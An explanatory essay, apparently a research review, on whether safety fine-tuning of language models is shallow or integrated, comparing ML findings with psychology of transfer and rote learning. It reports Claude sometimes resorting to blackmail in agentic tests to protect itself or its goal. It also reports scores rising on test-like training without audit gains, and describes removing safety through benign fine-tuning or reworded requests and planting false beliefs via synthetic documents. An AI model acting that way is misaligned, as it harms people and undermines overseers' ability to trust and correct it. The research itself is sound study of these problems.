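# Is safety fine-tuning a shallow add-on or part of what a model knows?

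## What is safety fine-tuning, and what would make it an add-on?

Safety fine-tuning is training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests and behave well in other respects. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned from a very large amount of text. It clearly has an effect. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested three large commercial models on two standard sets of harmful requests, and the models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of them.

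Researchers disagree about how safety fine-tuning changes a model to make it refuse requests. The training may add a habit of refusing and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Such a habit should be easy to remove, and it should miss harmful requests that don't resemble the training examples. Or the training may connect with what the model has already learned about harm, intent and consequences, so that safe behaviour becomes part of how it handles requests in general. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between rote learning, which depends on the practised examples, and integrated learning, which connects to what the learner already understands. If the comparison with people is sound, it should help predict when safety training works and when it fails.

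### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are billions of adjustable numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed while people use the model. When a request comes in, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them with the help of the weights. These temporary numbers are the activations. At the end comes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a request $x$ is a product over its tokens:

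$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the reply before it. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the likely continuations of a reply that opens with "I cannot" differ from those of one that opens with "Sure".

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in trillions of tokens of text. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training for its open model family, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected maths, code and question-answering material,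 and a short stage that prepares the model for long documents.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations and train the model to reproduce the replies. This training raises the probability of each token in the example, much as pretraining does. The SFT set for the chat version of Olmo 3 had 2,152,112 prompts, of which about 110,000 (5%) came from safety datasets. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Between SFT and RL, the Olmo developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

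The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days to train as a base model and about nine more to turn into an assistant that reasons step by step. This difference is probably much of why people picture safety as something added at the end. But a short stage of training could still deeply change what the model learned in the long one.

### One harmful request, before and after

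*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the request "Provide detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house" as an illustration. Pretraining gave the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, no rule for answering or refusing such requests. The model spreads its probability over whatever tends to follow such text, which could be a list of steps, another question of the same kind, or an objection. On a test set of 330 harmful instructions, its replies were harmful 68.6% of the time.

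The chat version of Llama-2-7B has the same architecture, but safety training and other fine-tuning have changed its weights. On the same test, 0% of its replies were harmful. Its answer about the house begins with "I cannot fulfill your request" and is 325 tokens long.

So the training has to move probability from the list of steps to a refusal the model can already produce. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that base models from three families refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, against 90% for the matching chat models. Some recent base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts copied from the web into their pretraining data. A "base model" may also have been trained on instruction data already. The Olmo team put instruction examples into midtraining, and readers of the Kissane post pointed out that the makers of Qwen2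 did something similar. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, in short, blunt statements where its chat counterpart gave long moral explanations. The exact rates deserve little weight, since small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a great deal.

Latif and colleagues tested the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion weights, after each stage of training on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to decline. A second model classified 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe. That rate fell to 8.9% after a first round of SFT on examples with step-by-step reasoning, and to 3.0% after a further round on ordinary chat examples. It rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after RL. Nearly all of the drop came from imitating examples, and the later stages, which mostly served other purposes, left the rate slightly higher.

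RL doesn't inherently make a model safer either. When the Olmo developers ran RL directly on the base model with general-purpose prompts, the resulting model gave unsafe responses on 55.7% of SORRY-Bench, a higher rate than the base model's. These versions differ in their data and in much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL. But it suggests that we can infer little about a model's safety from its training method without knowing what the examples and rewards contained.

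### Four things "shallow" can mean

Researchers who call safety training shallow may mean that it changes only a few tokens of the reply, changes only a few weights or internal directions, adds little information, or changes behaviour only in familiar situations. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few **tokens** of the reply, enough to start a refusal. How far into the reply the changes extend depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a variant of DPO with a staged training order and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses unsafe text at each token position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale with this variant, compared with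 3.3 for standard DPO.

The claim about the **network** can mean two things. One is that training adjusts few weights. With LoRA, a popular method, developers leave the original weights alone and train small extra matrices that amount to less than 1% of the model. The other is that a behaviour depends on few directions, where a direction is a pattern across the activations that can be stronger or weaker. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers switched refusals on or off by manipulating a small set of directions, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

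A mechanism this narrow is not necessarily an add-on, because it can come from pretraining. Kissane and colleagues found the same refusal direction at work in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, before any chat training. Refusal is also only one part of behaving well. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing the processes underneath. They class it as a hypothesis about particular models, not yet a settled explanation.

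The claim about **information** goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that later training mostly selects how the model expresses it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the hypothesis in *LIMA* after fine-tuning a model on just 1,000 examples. Thirteen of those examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent.

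A count of examples is a rough measure. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with an exact one:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use the model's weights $\theta$. If the number is small, the model already held most of what the task needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the study searches for short programs and reports upper bounds. For the larger Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised accuracy on school maths problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. The experiments covered only maths, translation and instruction following, so they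 don't show how many bits it takes to make a base model refuse reliably.

The same work shows that fine-tuning could change every weight in a model while adding very little information. One of its fine-tuning datasets takes up about 30 million bits, and its smallest model has about 3 billion weights, so the data supply only about a hundredth of a bit per weight.

The last claim is about **reach**. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles while keeping the intent the same. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open chat model, complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those reworded in the most effective style. Reach describes how a model responds to requests, while the other three claims, about tokens, weights and bits, describe what the training changed.

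A model can be shallow in one of these ways and deep in another. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn at various points in a model's reply and read the activations there. The further a harmful reply had run, the more clearly the activations marked it as harmful. So a model whose refusals depend on the first tokens of its reply may still carry a signal of harm that gets stronger as the harmful text goes on.

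Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can also change behaviour broadly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude, Anthropic's model family, for agentic misalignment. The tests are fictional scenarios in which a model that can act through software tools could do harm, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goal. Training on about 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma improved its behaviour in the tests as much as training on roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble them. The smaller dataset also led to better results on a broader audit. Token counts are only a proxy for information, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a small change must be narrow.

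Late training isn't necessarily shallow, and safety training doesn't have to come late. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) builds safety into the first stage of training, and the resulting base model completed 11% of unsafe prompts, compared with 44% for a standard one. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about their intended principles before any safety fine-tuning. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on what the model has already learned.

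It is most useful to call safety training an add-on to the extent that the resulting behaviour depends on surface features of the requests used in training, and that someone can remove it while leaving the model's other abilities in place. If the training involves only a few tokens, weights or bits, that is at best a hint that it is an add-on.

### What the distinction has to predict

A distinction between rote and integrated safety training earns its keep only if it predicts something that researchers can check. There are three candidates:

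- **Carrying over to new situations.** Chats in which Claude only gave advice improved its conduct in tests where it acted through tools.
- **Removal by further fine-tuning.** Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on harmless dialogue summaries, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%.
- **Failure off-distribution, on inputs unlike the training data.** Safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost wholly of ordinary chats, and the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in the agentic tests.

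Researchers often measure carrying over and off-distribution failure differently, although the two can look like opposite sides of the same result. To measure carrying over, they take a model's average behaviour on a new kind of task. To measure off-distribution failure, they may search for the wording that does the most damage, as Latif and colleagues did with their 20 styles. A model can improve greatly on average and still fail on some wordings.

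If "rote" just means "fails on unfamiliar requests", then the prediction that rote safety training will fail on them is true by definition. Calling the training rote therefore requires some other evidence, gathered before testing the prediction.

The answer matters first to developers who publish a model's weights, because they cannot control what others do with them. A commercial service can put filters around its model, but Latif and colleagues point out that nobody can count on users of an open model to do the same, so the safety has to be in the weights. If that safety is an add-on, users need only one extra step to make the released model unsafe. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* therefore calls for tests of whether refusals survive changes that ordinary users can easily make.

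Companies can weaken a model's safety unintentionally when they adapt it for their own work. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that a model may quickly lose its safety when later training contains little or no safety data, even if the purpose is only to make it more capable. But the dialogue summaries that did so much damage to Llama-2-7B barely affected the chat version of Gemma, a small open model from Google, which went from 1.8% to 2.0%. A company would like to know in advance whether its own model will lose its safety.

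People who merely rely on a model mostly have test scores to judge it by, and these can mislead. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios much like the agentic tests, its score on those tests improved, but its misbehaviour in separate audits did not fall.

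## What does research on human learning say about rote and integrated knowledge?

Claude scored better on tests that resembled its training but did not improve in the audits. Pupils in school can show a similar pattern. A pupil who gets every practice sum right may be lost when the same sum appears in a word problem. Psychologists call the use of earlier learning in a new situation transfer. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, distinguish near transfer, to closely related contexts and tasks, from far transfer, to rather different ones. They use the term negative transfer for cases where earlier learning interferes with a new task.

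In the 1960s, the American psychologist David Ausubel gave the best-known account of the difference between rote and integrated learning. In his account, people integrate new material by connecting its meaning to what they already know, while people who learn by rote store only the words, as most people store a phone number. The outcome therefore depends on the learner as much as on the material. Two pupils can recite the same definition perfectly even if only one of them has connected it to anything else. Similarly, a model can refuse in the right words whether its learning was rote or integrated, so distinguishing the two requires other measurements.

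### Practice and overlap

Around 1900, many teachers believed that hard subjects trained general powers of the mind, so that a pupil who studied Latin would reason better about everything. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested a small version of that belief. Their subjects guessed the areas of paper rectangles, triangles, circles and irregular shapes, each between 20 and 90 square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles alone, making one to two thousand guesses and looking up the true area after each one. Finally, they repeated the first test without looking up the areas.

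Before practice, one subject, E.B., was off by 9.8 square centimetres on rectangles of the practised shape and by 10.5 on other shapes. E.B. finished practice with an average error of 0.4, but on the test was off by 4.1 on the rectangles and 7.9 on the other shapes. Training had removed more than half of the error on rectangles and a quarter of it elsewhere. Two of the six subjects got worse at the other shapes, by 18% and 75%. Skill also varied among the rectangles. One person's typical error was 6.2 at 41 square centimetres and 3.1 at 42, though with only ten guesses at each size, a single jump like this is weak evidence.

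Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements". Other early experiments fit this common-elements theory well. Starch (1911) had eight people multiply numbers in their heads, 50 problems a day for 14 days. They then gained 20 to 39 points more than seven untrained people on six other arithmetic tasks, but their memory span for numbers was no better. Kline (1909) found negative transfer. People who had practised crossing out the letters e and t improved less at crossing out nouns, verbs and other parts of speech than people who had not practised.

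Thorndike and Woodworth used the term "element" broadly. The subject who gained most on the unfamiliar shapes, Be., cut an average error of 28.0 to 5.2. Be. had noticed a constant tendency to guess wrong in one direction and had learned to correct for it, which helps as much with a circle as with a rectangle. Thorndike and Woodworth counted this habit as a shared element, and Thorndike later included ideas about method and general principles among the most important elements. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because any successful transfer can be attributed to some idea that the two tasks share. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone specifies the shared elements beforehand, for example from the wording and format of the tasks.

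### Learning the reason

Charles Judd, another American psychologist, thought that people apply what they learn to new situations by grasping a general principle. In an experiment he described in 1908, two groups of boys threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared to be. Only one group had heard an explanation of refraction, but both did about equally well at this depth. Then the experimenters reduced the depth to 4 inches, which meant the boys had to change their aim. Those who had only practised kept making large errors, while those who knew the theory adjusted quickly. They understood why their old aim had worked, so they could see that it would fail at the new depth.

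Judd published no scores and didn't report how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment with 90 boys of about fourteen, who fired an air gun at a target under 6 inches of water and then under 2. A third of the boys got no explanation. A third read a short account of refraction with a diagram, and the rest read the same account with one more sentence, which pointed out that the deeper the water, the farther an object lies from where it seems to be. The experimenters counted the shots each boy needed before he could hit the target reliably:

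| What the boys read | Average at 6 inches | Average at 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Account of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Account plus the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

The explanation helped, but much less than Judd reported. Boys given the fuller explanation needed 1.37 fewer shots than the untaught boys at the first depth and 1.40 fewer at the second. Their lead was therefore almost unchanged in shots, though it grew from 15% to 23% as a proportion of the shots needed. All three groups needed about three fewer shots at the second depth than at the first. The 1.40 was the only difference in the table that was large compared with the scatter in the scores. A defender of the common-elements theory could also fairly argue that the extra sentence in the fuller explanation was about the very thing that was going to change.

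Other psychologists directly compared memorising with understanding. In *Organizing and Memorizing* (1940), George Katona used card tricks, including one in which the performer repeatedly deals the top card face up and moves the next card to the bottom of the pack. The dealt cards have to alternate in colour, starting with red. With eight cards, the pack must start as red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black. Some of Katona's subjects memorised that order. Others learned how to work it out, by writing down the positions in which the cards will appear and filling in the colours. Either kind of learning is enough to perform this trick, but only the method still works if the performer moves two cards to the bottom each time. The subjects who had learned the method did much better on such variants.

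In *Productive Thinking* (1945), Max Wertheimer describes watching a class learn to find the area of a parallelogram by dropping perpendiculars from the two upper corners, extending the base line, and multiplying base by height. The pupils did this faultlessly until he drew a parallelogram standing on its short side. Some said they hadn't covered that yet, and others drew the usual lines, which now fell in the wrong places. A child who has seen that the triangle sticking out at one end fills the gap at the other can find the area of the turned figure. The child can also find the area of odd shapes in which a bulge on one side matches a dent on the other, and won't use the method where they don't match.

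Wertheimer's reports are classroom observations without a control group, so we can't tell from them how common either kind of pupil is. They do illustrate two ways rote learning goes wrong. A pupil may fail to use the rule where it applies because the figure looks unfamiliar, or use it where it doesn't apply because the figure looks right. Judd's untaught boys made the second mistake when they threw at 4 inches as they had at 12.

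### Knowledge that stays unused

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) showed that people often fail to use something they have understood when it is relevant. Subjects had to work out how to destroy a patient's stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to send many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students found it unaided.

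Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will go off under a large force, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive together. With this story in front of them and a hint that it might help, 76% of students found the solution to the medical puzzle. The story helped less when its underlying problem had less in common with the puzzle. When students read a version in which the general divides his army the same way but to put on an impressive parade, 49% found the solution.

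The experimenters then had 27 students memorise the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, as if for a memory test, before giving them the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help solved it, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint, and probably only one of those three used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, recalling about 33 of its 43 points. The groups were small, but the effect has held up. Pedone (2001) gives the usual solution rates from Gick and Holyoak's experiments as about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and another 50% after the hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

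So most of these students had the idea they needed, in a form they could use, and didn't think of it. They had not learned the story by rote in any ordinary sense, since they could follow it and retell it. But they had presumably linked it to what they knew about armies, and nothing in a question about tumours reminded them of it. Integrated knowledge therefore helps with a new case only if something in that case brings it to mind. A model would fail in the same way if it applied a sound principle about harm whenever the prompt mentioned safety, but missed its relevance in the middle of a long coding task.

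In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak looked at what helps people notice that a story they have read can help them solve a new puzzle. They tried to get people to draw the general idea out of a single story by asking for a summary, stating the principle or showing a diagram, but these methods did little good. Asking people how two different stories were alike worked better, and the better someone described what the stories shared, the more likely they were to solve the puzzle. Stating the principle did help when it came with two stories. Similar subject matter also helps. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that beginners in statistics or programming often draw on earlier examples from the same field, but that people do so far less when the two problems come from different fields and look unlike each other.

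Seeing a connection can also lead people to a wrong answer. In a further experiment from 1980, students had to think up their own ways to take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another, ten then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. That proposal doesn't work, because over time the rays do as much harm to the healthy tissue as to the tumour. So when people apply an idea to a very different problem, we shouldn't assume the result will always be right.

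### How far is far?

How far a fortress is from a tumour depends on what we measure. *When and where do we apply what we learn* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argues that a century of dispute about far transfer made little progress because researchers were comparing unlike things, and it breaks distance into nine dimensions. Three concern what the person has learned: whether it is a fixed procedure or a broad principle, whether the test looks for greater speed, greater accuracy or a better choice of approach, and whether the person only has to carry out what they learned or must also realise unprompted that it applies. Gick and Holyoak's hint changed only the last of these.

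The other six dimensions describe the setting. Suppose that a student learns in a statistics class that small samples are unreliable:

| Dimension | A near case | A far case |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Another opinion poll | A footballer's first few matches |
| Place | The same classroom | At home |
| Time | The same lesson | Years later |
| Purpose | An exam question | Choosing a car |
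| Company | Working alone | Arguing in a group |
| Format | A written question | A conversation |

The tests of Claude differed from its training in both purpose and format. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to advise users, then tested it as an agent that had to act on a dilemma of its own. The passage of time has no direct counterpart for a model, because a year of use doesn't change what it learned.

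Many psychologists doubt that far transfer happens much at all. In 1993 Douglas Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs, and he objected that many experiments reporting transfer had more or less told people to use what they had just learned. On that view, Gick and Holyoak's 92% measures how well students take a hint, and the 20% is the better measure of transfer. More recently, *Cognitive Training*, a review of meta-analyses, concluded that programmes meant to raise general mental ability have no overall far-transfer effect, with little real difference between types.

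That conclusion undermines the old belief that studying Latin trains the mind in general. It is less relevant to teaching people a principle and why it holds, because memory drills don't teach principles. Part of the disagreement may also come from loose definitions. Dinsmore (2014) cites a review of educational studies from 2003 to 2009, many of which never defined transfer. What people learn from good teaching may still transfer, but these findings should lower expectations of how far.

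In an older experiment that looks like a success, M. C. Barlow gave 38 pupils, aged twelve and thirteen, twelve 20-minute lessons on analogy, abstraction and generalising from cases. The pupils were tested on writing down the lesson of each of 15 Aesop's fables. They averaged 3.28 correct answers before the lessons and 5.35 after, while a matched group without the lessons averaged 3.16 and then 3.13. The fables were new material, but the pupils had practised going from a concrete case to a general statement, which is also what finding the moral of a fable requires. The result therefore fits both theories. When Barlow tested many of the pupils again a year later, the trained ones had kept their gains, but the untrained ones had caught up.

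John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that researchers were testing the transfer of learning in the wrong way. The usual test gives people a new problem to solve without help. They proposed tests of "preparation for future learning", which measure how well people learn something new when they have books, feedback or a teacher. In one of their examples, ten-year-olds and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, so by the usual test the college students' extra years of education had not transferred. But the college students asked much better questions, about the habitats that eagles depend on, while many of the children asked how big eagles are and what they eat.

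Thorndike and Woodworth had noticed this gap in their own work. They noted that they had measured ability on a single test, and that training might fail to improve a second skill but still help people learn it faster. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes a continuing divide between researchers who can hardly find transfer and those who find it everywhere once they know where to look. Much of the disagreement may come from what each group counts as transfer. The idea that training can speed up later learning also suggests testing whether a safety-trained model that still fails on a new kind of request needs fewer corrective examples to get it right, which average refusal rates don't measure.

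### Forgetting and overwriting

Understanding also seems to help people remember. Katona asked people to learn a string of 24 digits, 581215192226293336404347. Some learned it in groups of three. Others looked for the rule, which is to start at 5 and add three and four in turn, giving 5, 8, 12, 15, 19 and so on. The two groups did about equally well soon afterwards, but three weeks later only people who had looked for the rule could still produce the whole string. They had far less to remember, since the starting number and the two steps are enough to rebuild it.

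Ausubel offered a more general explanation, that new material tied to a broader idea is easier to recall because the broader idea leads back to it. He also held that the broader idea gradually absorbs the details. A student who once knew five arguments for free trade may be left with only a sense that trade is good for countries. On this account, integrated learning preserves the gist but not the exact wording. If models were similar, a well-taught model might lose its standard refusal phrases early but still decline harmful requests in different words. A test that searched for those phrases would wrongly count this as lost safety.

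Katona and Ausubel studied what people forget over weeks, without trying to make them unlearn it. Fine-tuning actively changes a model, and a malicious user fine-tunes it to destroy what it learned. So these studies can't by themselves support a claim that integrated safety training will resist retraining.

Experiments on interference bear more directly on this question. Subjects learn one list of word pairs, then a second list, and then return to the first. Charles Osgood wrote in a 1949 summary of this work that memory for the first list suffers if the second list pairs the old cues with new answers, but suffers less when the new answers are close in meaning to the old ones. In his own experiment, people learned to answer the letters "c.m." with "elated", and later with "high", "left" or "low". In an experiment by Bugelski, people who learned new answers to old cues got worse at the original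 list, while people whose second list also had new cues did not.

By that rule, the surest way to undo a refusal is to train the model to comply with the same request, and training on unrelated material should do little harm. The dialogue summaries that made Llama-2-7B less safe don't fit the rule. That could mean that the rule fails for neural networks, or that the summaries are more closely related to refusal within the network than they seem to us.

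These experiments mostly used nonsense syllables and arbitrary pairs, which people could hardly learn except by rote. Ausubel expected connected prose to behave differently. In 1968 he and two colleagues had students read a passage on Zen Buddhism and then one on Buddhism in general, and the second passage improved their memory of the first. New learning that overlaps with old learning can evidently strengthen it when the learner understands both. But the second passage was not meant to replace the first, so the study did not test deliberate retraining. Research on extinction, in which an animal or person stops responding once the reward or punishment stops, is closer to retraining.

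### Predictions for safety training

Take two models that do equally well on requests like those in their training, one whose safety training is integrated and one whose training is rote. Let $s_I(d)$ and $s_R(d)$ be the share of cases that each gets right at a distance $d$ from that training. If the psychology applies, the gap

$$g(d)=s_I(d)-s_R(d)$$

should start near zero and widen as the cases get less familiar. It can't widen for ever. Given how rarely people manage far transfer, both models should sooner or later do no better than if they had had no safety training, so the gap ought to be largest at some middle distance. The evidence for the widening itself is moderate. Katona's card tricks support it, while in the 1941 shooting experiment the lead hardly changed in absolute terms, although the step from one depth to another was a short one. Matching the two models on familiar cases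 matters here, because otherwise a gap at a distance may only mean that one of them learned more to begin with.

On inputs unlike its training data, a model that learned safety by rote can be expected to miss harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and to refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Integrated training should reduce both kinds of mistake. A fair test has to count both, since a model can avoid nearly all misses by refusing almost everything. Gick and Holyoak's results with students suggest that a model may fail to use even good understanding when nothing in the request prompts it. If a slight reminder corrects a model's mistake on a strange prompt, the fault is different from one that persists after the reminder.

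The prediction that integrated safety training will last longer under further fine-tuning is the weakest of the three, because it applies studies of forgetting to overwriting. Knowledge with many links may be easier to rebuild from what remains, as Katona's subjects rebuilt the digits from a rule. But if safe behaviour in a model depends on the same internal machinery as its other abilities, any training that alters those abilities could disturb it, while a separate rote habit might survive. Psychology doesn't settle which effect is larger in a network.

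The common-elements theory offers a simpler, rival prediction. How well safety training carries over to a new case should depend only on how much the case overlaps with the training examples in wording, format and required response. If the overlap is equal, it should make no difference whether the examples came with reasons. The theory explains misses and misfires without appealing to understanding, and it predicts that the loss from retraining will depend on how far the new examples attach different responses to the old cues. It implies that a model should be trained on whatever it will face, but the National Academies note, in a chapter on training people for work, that training generally can't anticipate every circumstance in which someone will have to perform.

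Overlap and integration usually go together, because a training set with varied examples and explanations also covers more situations. To separate their effects, a developer would need to train two models on examples that resemble the test cases equally closely, but give only one model something to connect the examples to. If both models then did equally well on unfamiliar cases, Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would be enough to explain the result without appealing to understanding.

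## How can rote and integrated learning be told apart in a language model?

Suppose a developer trains those two models, and the one whose examples included reasons does better on unfamiliar requests. If that result were the only evidence that its learning was integrated, the argument would be circular. If the model had done no better, the developer could just as easily have said that it hadn't integrated the reasons.

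Researchers can look for separate evidence in three places. The first is the training, for instance whether the model saw one sentence a thousand times or the same content in many forms. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model can memorise an explanation as easily as a rule. The second is what the model infers from the material. Drawing a conclusion from a fact is already a kind of transfer, so success at inference can't explain that transfer, though it might predict something else, such as whether the knowledge will survive more fine-tuning. The third is how the model represents the material in its activations.

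### Same recital, different storage

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in the same order. A model trained on this text learned to reproduce it almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half, and it got 9.7% right. When the training text contained five biographies of each person, with the sentences reworded and shuffled, the score was 96.6%.

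They also used probes to look inside the models before any training on questions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In the model trained on one biography of each person, the probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until it reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently stored the employer as whatever comes after those particular sentences, with hardly any link to the person. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the probe could read almost all six facts before the biography had stated any of them. Partial variety led to intermediate scores, with 41% for five rewordings in a fixed order and 70% for five shuffles of the same sentences.

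So we can tell apart two models that recite equally well before testing them, by looking at how they were taught or how they represent what they learned. How a model was taught is not a perfect guide, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training instead of saving them for later, a model with only one biography of each person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people who weren't in the practice questions.

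### How deeply a model holds a fact

Most models in use have learned from text that nobody controlled this closely, so researchers often plant facts themselves and study those. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

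Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting a fact in a model. The first was to assert it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The second was AlphaEdit, which rewrites the particular weights linking a subject to a fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated texts that take the fact for granted. For SDF, they mixed 40,000 of these texts, including news articles and textbook passages, with as many ordinary web pages.

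Their measure, belief depth, has three parts: generality, robustness and representation. One false fact they planted was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. To test representation, they trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and checked how the probes classified the planted fact.

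AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The system prompt did well on generality, except with the most absurd facts, and the probes usually classified its facts as true, but the model often gave them up when challenged. The facts planted by SDF did well on both measures and mostly survived the challenges. If Slocum and colleagues had tested only inference, they would have rated a sentence in the prompt almost as deeply held as a fact learned from 40,000 documents.

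Even SDF had trouble with the absurd facts. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found differences with a stricter probe that the ordinary one had missed. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and searched for any pattern in the activations that would separate true from false, including on facts left out of the search. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods and missed only some of the most plausible ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe identified, because the generated documents used more words of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have detected that.

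The most useful result for distinguishing rote from integrated learning comes from an appendix experiment in which Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them, with paraphrases of a single text at one extreme. More variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about the fact it had been taught, but it greatly improved the model's reasoning about the fact's consequences. The way the fact was taught therefore predicted how well the model reasoned from it, even when the amount of text and direct recall were about equal. A defender of the common-elements theory could reply that varied documents also overlap with more of the test questions.

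A model sometimes holds a planted belief but doesn't use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments SDF reliably changed a model's answers to direct questions, but the belief often didn't come up in other tasks. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak's students could retell the fortress story but didn't use it. The remedy for SDF was to drop two parts of the recipe that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop a model from mentioning its new fact everywhere.

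The model may also only be playing along. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling a model without SDF training to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they asked it to scrutinise its answers, while the SDF models mostly withstood that scrutiny. This is decent evidence against simple pretence, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that beliefs from SDF, like any belief in a model, remain open to worries about role-play and dependence on context.

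The measures can also disagree. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They used a Jacobian lens to translate activations in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model produced many of these when it processed a false fact, and the trained model produced almost none. By this measure, the belief was as deep as one from SDF. But when a user pushed back, the trained model abandoned its facts more readily than SDF models did.

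Sutradhar and Roger then used RL to stop the model from citing the tag as its source, and they warn that this made their behavioural measure harder to trust. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to pass a test of how deeply it had learned safety, that test would no longer provide independent evidence.

### Rote facts that become useful later

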